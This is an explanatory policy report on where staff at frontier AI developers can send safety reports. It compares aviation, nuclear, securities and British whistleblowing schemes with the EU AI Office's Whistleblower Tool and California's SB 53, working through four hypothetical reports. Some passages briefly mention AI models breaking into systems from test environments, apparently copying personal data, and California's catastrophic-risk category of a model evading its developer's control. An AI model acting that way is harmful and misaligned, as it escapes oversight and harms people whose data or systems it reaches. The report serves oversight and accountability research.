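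NASA has no authority to correct problems itself, so the system depends on what others do with its warnings. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA's record before the collision is discouraging, because it had already collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft in recent years. "The data was in their own systems," the NTSB's chair said, in Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

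NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that local air traffic controllers had raised concerns and the FAA had not acted on their recommendations. The NTSB included that failure in its probable cause finding. According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the FAA mostly reviewed close calls one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. The NTSB also heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reporting because reports made the facility look bad.

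The FAA had the reports, the authority and the aviation expertise, but did not act. A separate recipient can encourage people to report, but it can't make the regulator study the reports.

Much of the aviation arrangement would work poorly for frontier AI. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing a name, a date and a flight number, because thousands of other pilots could have filed the report. If only six people have seen the results in Report B, removing the researcher's name does little to conceal her identity, and removing enough detail to conceal it would also remove the finding.

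The waiver would also protect AI engineers less. It shields people from FAA penalties, but AI engineers don't hold government licences. They have more to fear from their employer, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not stop a dismissal. NASA's third step would send some of the most serious AI reports to enforcers with the reporter's name attached. Report C describes a suspected theft and Report D a computer break-in, so both may involve crimes.

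Warning other companies is the part that would transfer best. Anthropic discovered its April break-in only in July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If someone had noticed the break-in in April and reported it to a body like NASA, that body could have warned all developers to check their test environments for open internet connections, without naming Anthropic.

### Nuclear power: a separate forum for retaliation

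The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and many other users of radioactive material, inspects them and can fine them. It took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025, down from 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). It also receives workers' safety reports, which it calls allegations. The NRC got 268 in 2023 and 261 in 2024, most of them containing one to three concerns.

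Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about facilities that handle nuclear materials, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. Some of the rest were wrong, and some were too vague to check, like an anonymous complaint about the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. A recipient of AI safety reports should expect something similar, and a low substantiation rate would not by itself mean that staff were wasting its time.

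A nuclear worker whose employer retaliates can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate the worker and pay compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot order those remedies, but it can investigate the same events and penalise the company, because a plant is less safe when people are afraid to report problems. If the Department of Labor upholds a complaint, the NRC may write to the company to ask what it is doing about the effect on other staff. When the finding is already widely known, the letter is public, so the workforce can see that the regulator is interested. The NRC sent no such letters in 2024.

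This arrangement separates the worker's remedy from the safety investigation, but the safety regulator still gets involved in employment disputes. Retaliation was one of the largest categories of concern raised with the NRC about reactors in 2024, and about 41 percent of those complaints contained enough facts to justify an investigation. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had upheld none of the 2024 complaints, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the few it had closed, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew.

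The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates retaliation. It made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. If the two sides settle, the NRC drops its retaliation investigation. This may suit a worker who wants to move on, but the regulator loses a chance to learn whether the company treats other people the same way.

The proposed federal law on AI whistleblowers would also send retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. This division seems sensible for AI, since the few experts available could better spend their time on safety than on judging dismissals. The body that receives safety reports should still learn the outcome of retaliation complaints, as the NRC does.

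The Saint Lucie plant in Florida shows what an enforcing recipient can do with several reports at once. Allegations from people on the site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, enough to trigger a closer review. One NRC team interviewed 12 people from departments such as engineering and maintenance, who felt free to raise concerns. Another interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. Inspectors returned in March 2025, spoke to 29 staff and found no new problems.

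More recent NRC figures, which include sources outside the plant, show 21 allegations in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 2 in the first half of 2026. The drop could mean that the plant improved or that people gave up on reporting, but the follow-up interviews make improvement more likely.

Nuclear power is closer in scale to frontier AI than aviation is. The median reactor site produced three allegations in 2024, so a small office could follow up each one properly. The interviews also suggest that inspectors could protect sources in small teams by asking everyone in a department the same questions, so that the employer learns less about who complained. Inspectors can also find out whether staff are afraid to speak up without first settling how dangerous a model is.

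Ganz and Koch want the recipients of AI safety reports to publish regular case figures. The NRC does not publish allegation counts for most of its smaller licensees, because doing so would make it easier for the employer to work out who had reported. Because there are only a handful of AI developers, a recipient would probably have to combine figures from several companies or years before publishing them.

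The bigger difference is that Saint Lucie's owner needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, so it has to let inspectors in. In most countries an AI developer needs no licence to train a model, and a recipient that wanted to interview 75 of the developer's staff would need a new legal power or the company's consent.

### Finance: penalties that pay for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigates tips, takes companies to court and pays the people who helped. Under a 2010 law, someone who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC pays these awards from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties. It may pay more to people who also reported internally, and less to those who delayed reporting or took part in the wrongdoing.

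The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) reported that the previous year's awards had come to $255 million and that the agency lost 17 percent of its staff during 2025.

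The next year also began badly, with the SEC denying all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that by August total payments were slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was at a historic low. Both articles come from an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers. A few very large awards can swing a year's total, and awards often follow tips from years earlier, so these figures don't prove that the SEC has stopped taking tips seriously. But someone deciding whether to risk a career by reporting can't count on an award.

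Awards would not encourage Report B, because it involves no breach and so there would be no penalty to share. They might encourage Report A if a law punishes misleading safety claims, but the penalties would have to be large. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk.

### The Madoff complaints

The SEC's best-known failure happened before it had this award programme. From 2000 onward Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival investment firm, repeatedly warned the agency that Bernard Madoff's steady profits were not believable. In 2005 he sent a long list of warning signs and said Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it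 fictitious.

In 2009, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reported that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008. The agency had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but had never properly checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place. When staff caught him in contradictions, they accepted his explanations.

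Kotz attributed much of this to inexperience. The enforcement staff who handled the 2005 complaint did not understand the significance of Markopolos's analysis and were sceptical of it almost from the start. They focused mostly on narrower legal questions, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. Madoff registered, and they later closed the case. Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered, so a more independent SEC would probably have made the same mistake. Some private firms with no power to demand documents had done basic checks on Madoff and decided not to invest.

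A few well-chosen questions to outside institutions would have exposed the fraud, although Kotz had the benefit of hindsight and the SEC receives a great many complaints that produce no results.

This lesson applies to frontier AI with very little adjustment, because it does not depend on the number of companies or the size of their teams, and the SEC failed even though fraud was plainly illegal. Lawyers who received Report B could easily do what the SEC's staff did and spend months on whether the developer had filed the right document while the model finished training. Report B would also be harder to check. An investigator could have asked a clearing house about Madoff's trades, but someone checking Report B would need access to the unreleased model and the skill to test it.

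### What the British study found

Some prescribed persons in Britain have strong enforcement powers, while others cannot investigate individual reports. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025) is the most detailed recent account of how prescribed persons handle reports. The government commissioned it, and the researchers gathered evidence between September and December 2023. They reviewed 67 publications, held six focus groups and interviewed 14 whistleblowers, 8 employers and representatives of 13 prescribed persons. They also analysed tribunal statistics and five years of prescribed persons' annual reports.

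Most participating whistleblowers had found it easy to identify the right prescribed person, usually through their own experience, research or advice from a charity or similar organisation. Other participants described more difficulty, and one prescribed person said up to 90 percent of the disclosures it received were outside its remit. Recipients sometimes forwarded such reports but more often told the worker to go elsewhere. A whistleblower and an employer pointed out that the technology sector has no regulator of its own, so workers have no obvious body to approach.

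The NRC does this better when a concern falls under a state regulator's authority. It explains the arrangement to the worker and passes the concern on itself, leaving out the worker's name if the worker asks.

Feedback varied widely. Several prescribed persons kept in regular contact with the worker, while one generally had no further contact after receiving a report. Whistleblowers complained that they received only an acknowledgement, or that one body after another told them it had no authority over the subject. They had generally expected the recipient to investigate and to protect them from their employer, and some were surprised to learn that it usually could not protect them.

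The prescribed persons explained that they often treat a report as one piece of intelligence about a company, which may influence the next inspection without leading to a separate investigation. Some said they lacked the power to investigate, and others said they lacked the money. They also said that first reports often contained too little information and that some workers did not answer follow-up questions. Confidentiality could also stop them from telling a worker about action they had taken.

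Both sides may be describing the same cases, since workers often cannot see what happens to their reports. The intelligence approach has another weakness for frontier AI, which is that there may be too few reports to reveal a pattern. A regulator with thousands of companies can keep a report on file and wait for similar ones, but a regulator with five developers and a handful of reports a year needs to decide on each report when it arrives.

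The study is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but not how often. Grant Thornton deliberately chose a varied sample rather than a representative one, found some of its whistleblowers through campaigning organisations, and warned that the evidence leaned towards bad experiences. People whose reports led to a quick solution are hard to find. Only two employers attended the employers' focus group, and too few trade unions responded to hold a separate group for them. The researchers also tried to extract information from 6,784 tribunal documents with an AI model, but left out the results because the model made too many errors. They reached no overall verdict on whether the British system works.

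The official numbers also need care, because prescribed persons did not all count the same things. They reported 193,260 disclosures over the five years to March 2022. When The Pensions Regulator changed its policy on what to count, its annual figure fell by 99.9 percent.

The study also mentions that some British concerns go to American reward programmes instead. This is consistent with the SEC's figures, in which Britain was among the five foreign countries from which the agency received the most tips in 2025. If the British recipient for AI is weak, some staff in London may prefer to report to an American agency, and the British government may learn of their concerns only after that agency does.

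### Separating investigation from punishment

There is less reason in frontier AI than in aviation to separate enforcement from the body that receives reports, because removing a reporter's name protects them much less in a small team. But the case for combining the two roles is also weaker, since there is often no agreed standard to enforce. The choice matters more for some reports than for others.

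| Report | Recipient that only passes reports on | Recipient that also enforces |
|---|---|---|
| A: misleading results | Can alert a consumer or financial regulator, but cannot obtain the test records | Can demand the records and order a correction, if a law forbids misleading safety claims |
| B: dangerous model, no law broken | Can warn ministers and security agencies | Can do the same, but has no breach to punish |
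| C: poorly secured weights | Can alert a counter-intelligence service the same day | Can also restrict access, if the law sets security requirements |
| D: undisclosed break-in | Can tell the victim and the police | Can also demand the logs before anyone deletes them |

For A and D, the recipient's most useful power is obtaining evidence, which it can have without the power to fine anyone. The NTSB, for example, can compel companies to hand over documents and testimony, but it can only make recommendations, not punish them. A recipient of AI safety reports with similar powers could ask for a developer's test records without first having to suspect a breach. Staff might find it easier to approach than a prosecutor, though their employer could still guess who had reported.

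Someone must be required to answer recommendations. American law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to respond to recommendations the NTSB sends to the department. For Report B, the deadline would have to be a few days, and the law would have to specify whether the developer, a minister or both must reply.

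## Where a regulator already has authority: the EU AI Office

In the European Union, the choice of recipient was fairly easy. The AI Act of 2024 had already made the European Commission the supervisor of general-purpose AI models, the legal category that covers the models frontier developers sell. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, which opened an online tool for reports from insiders in November 2025.

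### The AI Office's authority

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. These articles matter most for a staff safety report:

- Articles 53 to 55 set the developers' duties. Every developer must keep technical documentation, for example. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
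- Article 87 applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.
- Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on models.
- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

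Article 87 is a single sentence that does not name the AI Office as a recipient or mention a reporting tool, so the Commission set up the channel on its own initiative.

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

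The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. In late August it sent developers formal questions about model security, independent testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The Commission has not named the developers that received the safety questions, and no public information links the questions to a staff report.

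National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on top of models. If an online shop builds a customer service system on another company's model, a national authority supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office also supervises most systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those that help run critical infrastructure.

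Because the duties in Article 55 are broad, much of the detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. A breach of the Code is therefore useful evidence that a company has broken the Act, but is not itself a breach of the Act.

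### Sending a report through the Whistleblower Tool

The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Suppliers can use it too, so someone at Irregular could have reported the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests.

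The worker can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission, the tool then opens a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask questions and the worker can answer anonymously.

Suppose that the security engineer in Report C, who suspects that a foreign state is copying his company's model weights, sent his report on Monday 7 September 2026. Pingen gives the AI Office's deadlines, which would have worked out roughly as follows:

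1. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, by 16 September.
2. It tells him within fourteen working days, by 25 September, whether it is competent to handle the case.
3. It tells him what it has done, or plans to do, within three months, in early December. In exceptional cases it can take six months, until March 2027.

The office can move faster than this, and for Report C it would have to.

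The AI Office will refer reports outside its authority to a suitable national channel, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). Three staff members receive all reports, and they need the worker's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI based this account on the Commission's published policies, which AIWI had helped to draft, and noted that it could not check how well the protections worked in practice.

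The Commission has released no figures on how many reports the tool has received, how many were within the AI Office's authority or what happened to them. The directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to national authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but this rule does not cover the Commission's own tool.

It is also unclear how many difficult reports the office could handle. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. That is a reasonable number for handling a few staff reports a year, but the same people also have to evaluate models for other purposes. Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 require the Commission to give the office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget process.

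The AI Office is also part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. The commissioner responsible for it, Henna Virkkunen, also oversees Europe's technological sovereignty and security, so she may have the same reasons as a national minister to find a report about a developer unwelcome.

### The two complaint channels

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, which a worker could easily mistake for the Whistleblower Tool.

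| | Whistleblower Tool | Complaints tool (Article 85) | Downstream channel (Article 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to the company | Any person or organisation | Companies that build systems on another company's model |
| Subject | Models and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | AI systems that it supervises | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by model developers |
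| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No |

The European Commission tells people not to use the general complaints tool for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which Reports A, C and D would mostly rely on. The downstream channel covers those articles, but *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026) explains that it is for companies. An engineer who wants to report a problem with their employer's model therefore has only one suitable form.

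Choosing the wrong channel could expose the engineer, because both complaint channels require a name and contact details. The privacy statement for the downstream channel allows the Commission to keep personal data for ten years after closing a file and lets the company under investigation see the file to defend itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

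### A Commission channel under a directive for national authorities

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), defines the "competent authority" that receives external reports as a national authority, so the AI Office does not qualify.

Under Article 6(4) of the directive, someone who reports a breach to an EU institution, body, office or agency qualifies for protection under the same conditions as someone who reports to a national authority. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. A worker who reports anonymously and is later identified still qualifies.

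The directive gives workers strong protection against retaliation. If a worker shows a court that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had good grounds. Employers can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights. A worker can lawfully disclose trade secrets if she meets the directive's conditions and has reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. But national courts or authorities handle retaliation claims, so the AI Office can't reinstate a worker who has been fired.

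Article 6(4) extends the directive's protection to reports made to the AI Office, but not its procedural rules. Those rules require a national authority to meet deadlines and follow up reports diligently. If a report falls outside its competence, it must pass the report securely to the competent authority and tell the worker. The AI Office has promised to do much the same, and AIWI calls the Office's commitment on confidentiality unprecedented for an EU-level body. But these promises are Commission policy, which the Commission could change far more easily than a member state could escape the directive.

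The difference could matter to a worker who hears nothing and wants to go to the press. The directive lets workers go public if an external report produces no appropriate action in time, but it defines external reporting as reporting to national authorities. A worker who had reported only to the AI Office could argue that Article 6(4) puts her in the same position as someone who had reported to a national authority, while her employer could argue that it protects her report but does not start the waiting period for going public. Sending the same report to a national authority would avoid the argument, but more people would then know about the report.

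In a guide written before the tool opened, Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, since they could refer cases to EU bodies. Whether this holds depends on the country. In Ireland, where several American developers have their European offices, the government had not yet named a prescribed person for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote. A worker there could still report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, whose remit is not limited to AI.

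### Protection before and after 2 August 2026

For the tool's first eight months, the law might not have protected workers who used it. Article 87 did not apply until 2 August 2026, so a worker who reported a breach of the AI Act before then had to rely mainly on the AI Office's confidentiality, as Pingen explains. Workers already had protection if their report also concerned another field covered by the directive, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or network security. AIWI argued that the AI Act was itself a product safety law, so the directive already covered it. The Commission's position was more cautious, and a worker would have been unwise to risk their job by relying on AIWI's reading.

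Since 2 August, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act in their own right. Workers still depend on national courts and on the quality of each country's whistleblower law. Koivula and Koch note that in 2024 the Commission found that several countries needed to improve their laws, including their rules against retaliation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but did not change Article 87 or delay its start date of 2 August 2026, which remained the Act's general starting date. The amendment entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not change the Commission's powers over models.

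The delay still narrows what some workers can report. A duty is hard to breach before it applies, so someone working on a high-risk system may have to show that a breach is very likely once the duty begins. Frontier developers' duties under Article 55 were not delayed.

The amendments also gave the AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. The office can order a company to keep data and documents, and can enforce cooperation with daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

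This resembles the American nuclear regulator's ability to interview workers at a plant. But the new powers apply to systems, such as chatbots, and not to the supervision of models under Articles 88 to 94. They also stop at the EU's borders, while the people who train most frontier models work in California or London. To investigate a model, the AI Office has to rely on demanding documents and testing the model.

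### Misleading results, stolen weights and an undisclosed break-in

The AI Office has considerable power to act on Report A, in which a company published only the lowest of five scores for help with cyberattacks. The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks, and it recommends giving evaluators versions of a model with minimal safeguards if they exist. The office could use Article 91 to ask for all five results. A company that sent only one would risk a fine for giving the Commission misleading information.

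The evaluator's case would be weaker if the company had privately given the AI Office all five scores and misled only the public, because the company might then have met its duties under the Act. The complaint would belong with a consumer or financial authority, and the directive would protect the evaluator for reporting to either one if the report concerned a breach of EU law in that authority's field.

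Report C fits the Act well, since Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories of the Code must defend their models against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. An account inside the company that copies weights would count as an insider threat, whoever controls it. The engineer can't prove his suspicion, but the directive covers reasonable suspicions.

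An employee who reports a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, to the AI Office may wait seven working days for an acknowledgement, although the Code gives the company only five days to report the same breach. The employee may want to call their country's counter-intelligence service instead, but the directive protects reports to the employer, designated authorities and EU bodies, so that call would be protected only if the country had designated the service. The directive also leaves national security and classified information to member states. The employee would be safer reporting to the AI Office and asking it, in the first line, to alert the service immediately.

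If the break-in in Report D counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, a company that signed the Code had five days to tell the AI Office. The engineer's report would then show both the incident and the failure to report it. The office could demand the test logs under Article 91, although it would need to ask quickly.

The company's best defence might be that the model was not yet on the EU market. OpenAI could have tried this argument for one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, because that model was unreleased. If the model copied personal data, the engineer can also report to a national data protection authority, which can act whether or not the AI Act applies. He may have to go to that authority to make sure somebody tells the victim, since Articles 91 to 93 do not oblige the AI Office to do so.

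### Dangerous models that the Act may not cover

Report B is the hardest case for the European scheme, because the dangerous model is still in training and has no release date. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The researcher's company may therefore have no obligations under the Act for this model yet.

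Some arguments support her view. Under the Code, companies are expected to do some of their safety work before release, and the recommended minimum for evaluators is twenty business days with a model. Kodama and Chen also quote Commission guidelines under which companies outside the Code can expect more requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle". The Commission evidently thinks its interest in a model begins before release, at least if the model is heading for the EU market.

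The directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur" and acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, which helps her. She could argue that releasing the model with its present safeguards would breach Article 55, and that her managers seem very likely to do so. This is hard to establish without a release date, and harder still if the company plans only to use the model internally. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether reports about risks from internal use qualify for protection at all. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report is within scope, even if she is wrong about the law. But she would be relying on a court to find her reading reasonable after she had lost her job.

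The Commission invites a wider range of reports through the tool than the directive covers. When the tool opened, the Commission asked for reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as AIWI quotes it. A researcher could reasonably send Report B in response, and the AI Office might find it very useful. But if she reports a danger without a breach, her only protection may be the office's confidentiality, which would do little to hide her identity if only six people have seen the results.

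What the AI Office could do next is also uncertain. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first suspecting a breach, which many regulators cannot do, but the Act must cover the model. Article 93 allows the Commission to require safeguards or keep a model off the market, but does not expressly allow it to halt a training run. If the company never offers the model in Europe, the AI Office could probably only ask about the company's other models and warn somebody else.

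Member states could close part of this gap. The directive allows them to extend protection to matters it does not cover, so a country could protect reports of serious danger even when no one has broken the law. This would make Report B safer to send but would not give the AI Office any new power to act on it.

### Staff whose contracts are not under EU law

The AI Act applies to American developers that sell models in Europe, but the directive does not protect most of their staff. According to Koivula and Koch, it protects people only if EU law governs their professional relationship. They include people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract, regardless of citizenship. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract falls outside both groups, even if her report shows a clear breach of Article 55.

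She can still use the tool. AIWI suggests she might want to because it is confidential and the AI Office has expertise, much as Europeans send tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It adds that she might separately qualify for protection under the SEC's programme if her information shows that the company misled shareholders, and advises her to see a lawyer first.

Companies that signed the Code of Practice promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. As Kodama and Chen describe it, the promise is not limited to staff in Europe or to breaches of the Act, so on paper it covers the researcher in Report B better than the directive does.

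But the company has only promised to follow a voluntary code. The AI Office could consider a broken promise when judging whether the company was complying with the Act, though the engineer probably could not enforce the promise in court. To challenge her dismissal, she would have to rely on the law where she works. A tester in London with an English contract would likewise have to rely on British law, which would treat the AI Office as an outsider unless a minister's order named it.

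## Where general law officers receive the reports: California, New York and the US federal government

European law does little for an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract, but California has its own law, SB 53. Staff reports under SB 53 go to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, whose office also handles fraud, privacy, pollution and much else. AI development is a small part of its work. New York's new frontier AI law has no provision for staff reports. A bill in Congress would protect reports to federal officials but doesn't say which official should deal with them.

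### Who may report in California

SB 53 gives its main protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the statute, which AGORA reproduces, a covered employee may report either of two things to the Attorney General or a federal authority:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
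- The developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

The first requires no breach of law, which is new in California. In both cases the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, because SB 53's whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property. (For company filings, a theft counts only if it causes death or injury.) On a narrower reading, the term covers only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risk.

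Everyone else must rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including SB 53, to any government or law enforcement agency. A recruiter who learns that her company hid an incident it had to report could tell the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or the police. If she reports a danger that involves no violation of law, neither statute protects her.

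Contractors are worse off, because both statutes protect only employees. LawAI thinks some people on long full-time contracts could persuade a court that they are employees. Staff at an outside evaluator such as METR have no protection under SB 53 if they report a client. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop evaluators from taking a concern to a regulator or to the developer's own board.

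SB 53 also applies only to companies that have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to have passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. More have probably passed it since, but developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so a worker at another company may not know whether the law covers her employer.

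### What happens to a report

Covered employees can call a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring confidentiality in its external channels, but the older hotline law partly makes up for this. Under that law, the Attorney General must keep the caller's identity confidential during the first review of a call, though it is unclear whether this duty continues afterwards. The Attorney General must also refer the call to the appropriate authority. SB 53 provides only that the Attorney General "may" pass on staff reports, so the duty to refer could cover a report made by phone but not one sent by letter.

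SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include other developers, foreign governments or the victims of an incident. Before sharing a report, the office must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A covered employee's report is exempt from disclosure under California's open records law. The exemption covers only reports made under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so the recruiter's report under section 1102.5 would need another exemption to be withheld.

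From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual, anonymized summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a separate summary of critical safety incidents. California will then have official figures on staff reports, while the EU's AI Office has released none. But the law does not require the Attorney General to count reports from other employees or to say what happened to any report.

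An employee who loses her job over a report brings her own case in court. Once she shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

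### The catastrophic threshold

The harm that makes a risk catastrophic under SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
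3. evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI argues that workers can't reliably estimate whether a new kind of danger would kill 49 people or 51, and that this uncertainty will discourage them from reporting. The single-incident rule could also exclude a model that threatens hundreds of people in separate places at different times.

The list of three may exclude more reports than the number of deaths does. SB 53 does not treat an attack directed by a human as catastrophic unless it involves one of the listed weapons or the model has escaped control. A researcher who finds that a model could help a criminal gang shut down every hospital in Los Angeles would have trouble using the catastrophic-risk route, because the gang would be directing the attack. An earlier draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

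### Why companies report to the emergency office

That draft also gave the Attorney General a much larger role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill that would have companies report incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days and staff report to the same office. The office would also enforce the law, publish a yearly summary of both kinds of report, and decide by regulation which developers the law covered. The bill would set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 deaths. It would also protect contractors and people at outside firms that assessed catastrophic risk.

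By 5 September the Legislature had assigned the job of receiving incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The Department of Technology had taken over the question of which developers to cover, although it can only make recommendations. The Attorney General kept the job of receiving staff reports and the power to sue.

The second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (September 2025), lists changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, took away the Attorney General's power to write regulations and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list leaves out the change in who receives incident reports, and the analysis doesn't explain that change. One guess is that legislators thought companies would be more candid with an office that couldn't sue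 them, as the FAA thought pilots would be with NASA. Another is that they simply wanted an office that is used to emergencies.

LawAI finds it odd that a covered employee can't use SB 53 to report a catastrophic risk to the emergency office. Large developers must already send that office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If an employee tells the Attorney General that her company is hiding a danger, the obvious first step is to compare her report with the latest summary. The law lets the emergency office share incident reports with other state agencies, but has no provision about sharing these summaries.

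### What the Attorney General can do about a danger

LawAI's most serious criticism is that no recipient of these reports has clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law. The Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation. When LawAI wrote, no federal authority had established jurisdiction over such risks either.

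The penalties in SB 53 support this reading. The Attorney General can sue a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer commits a violation by failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework, or by making a misleading statement, but not simply by training a dangerous model.

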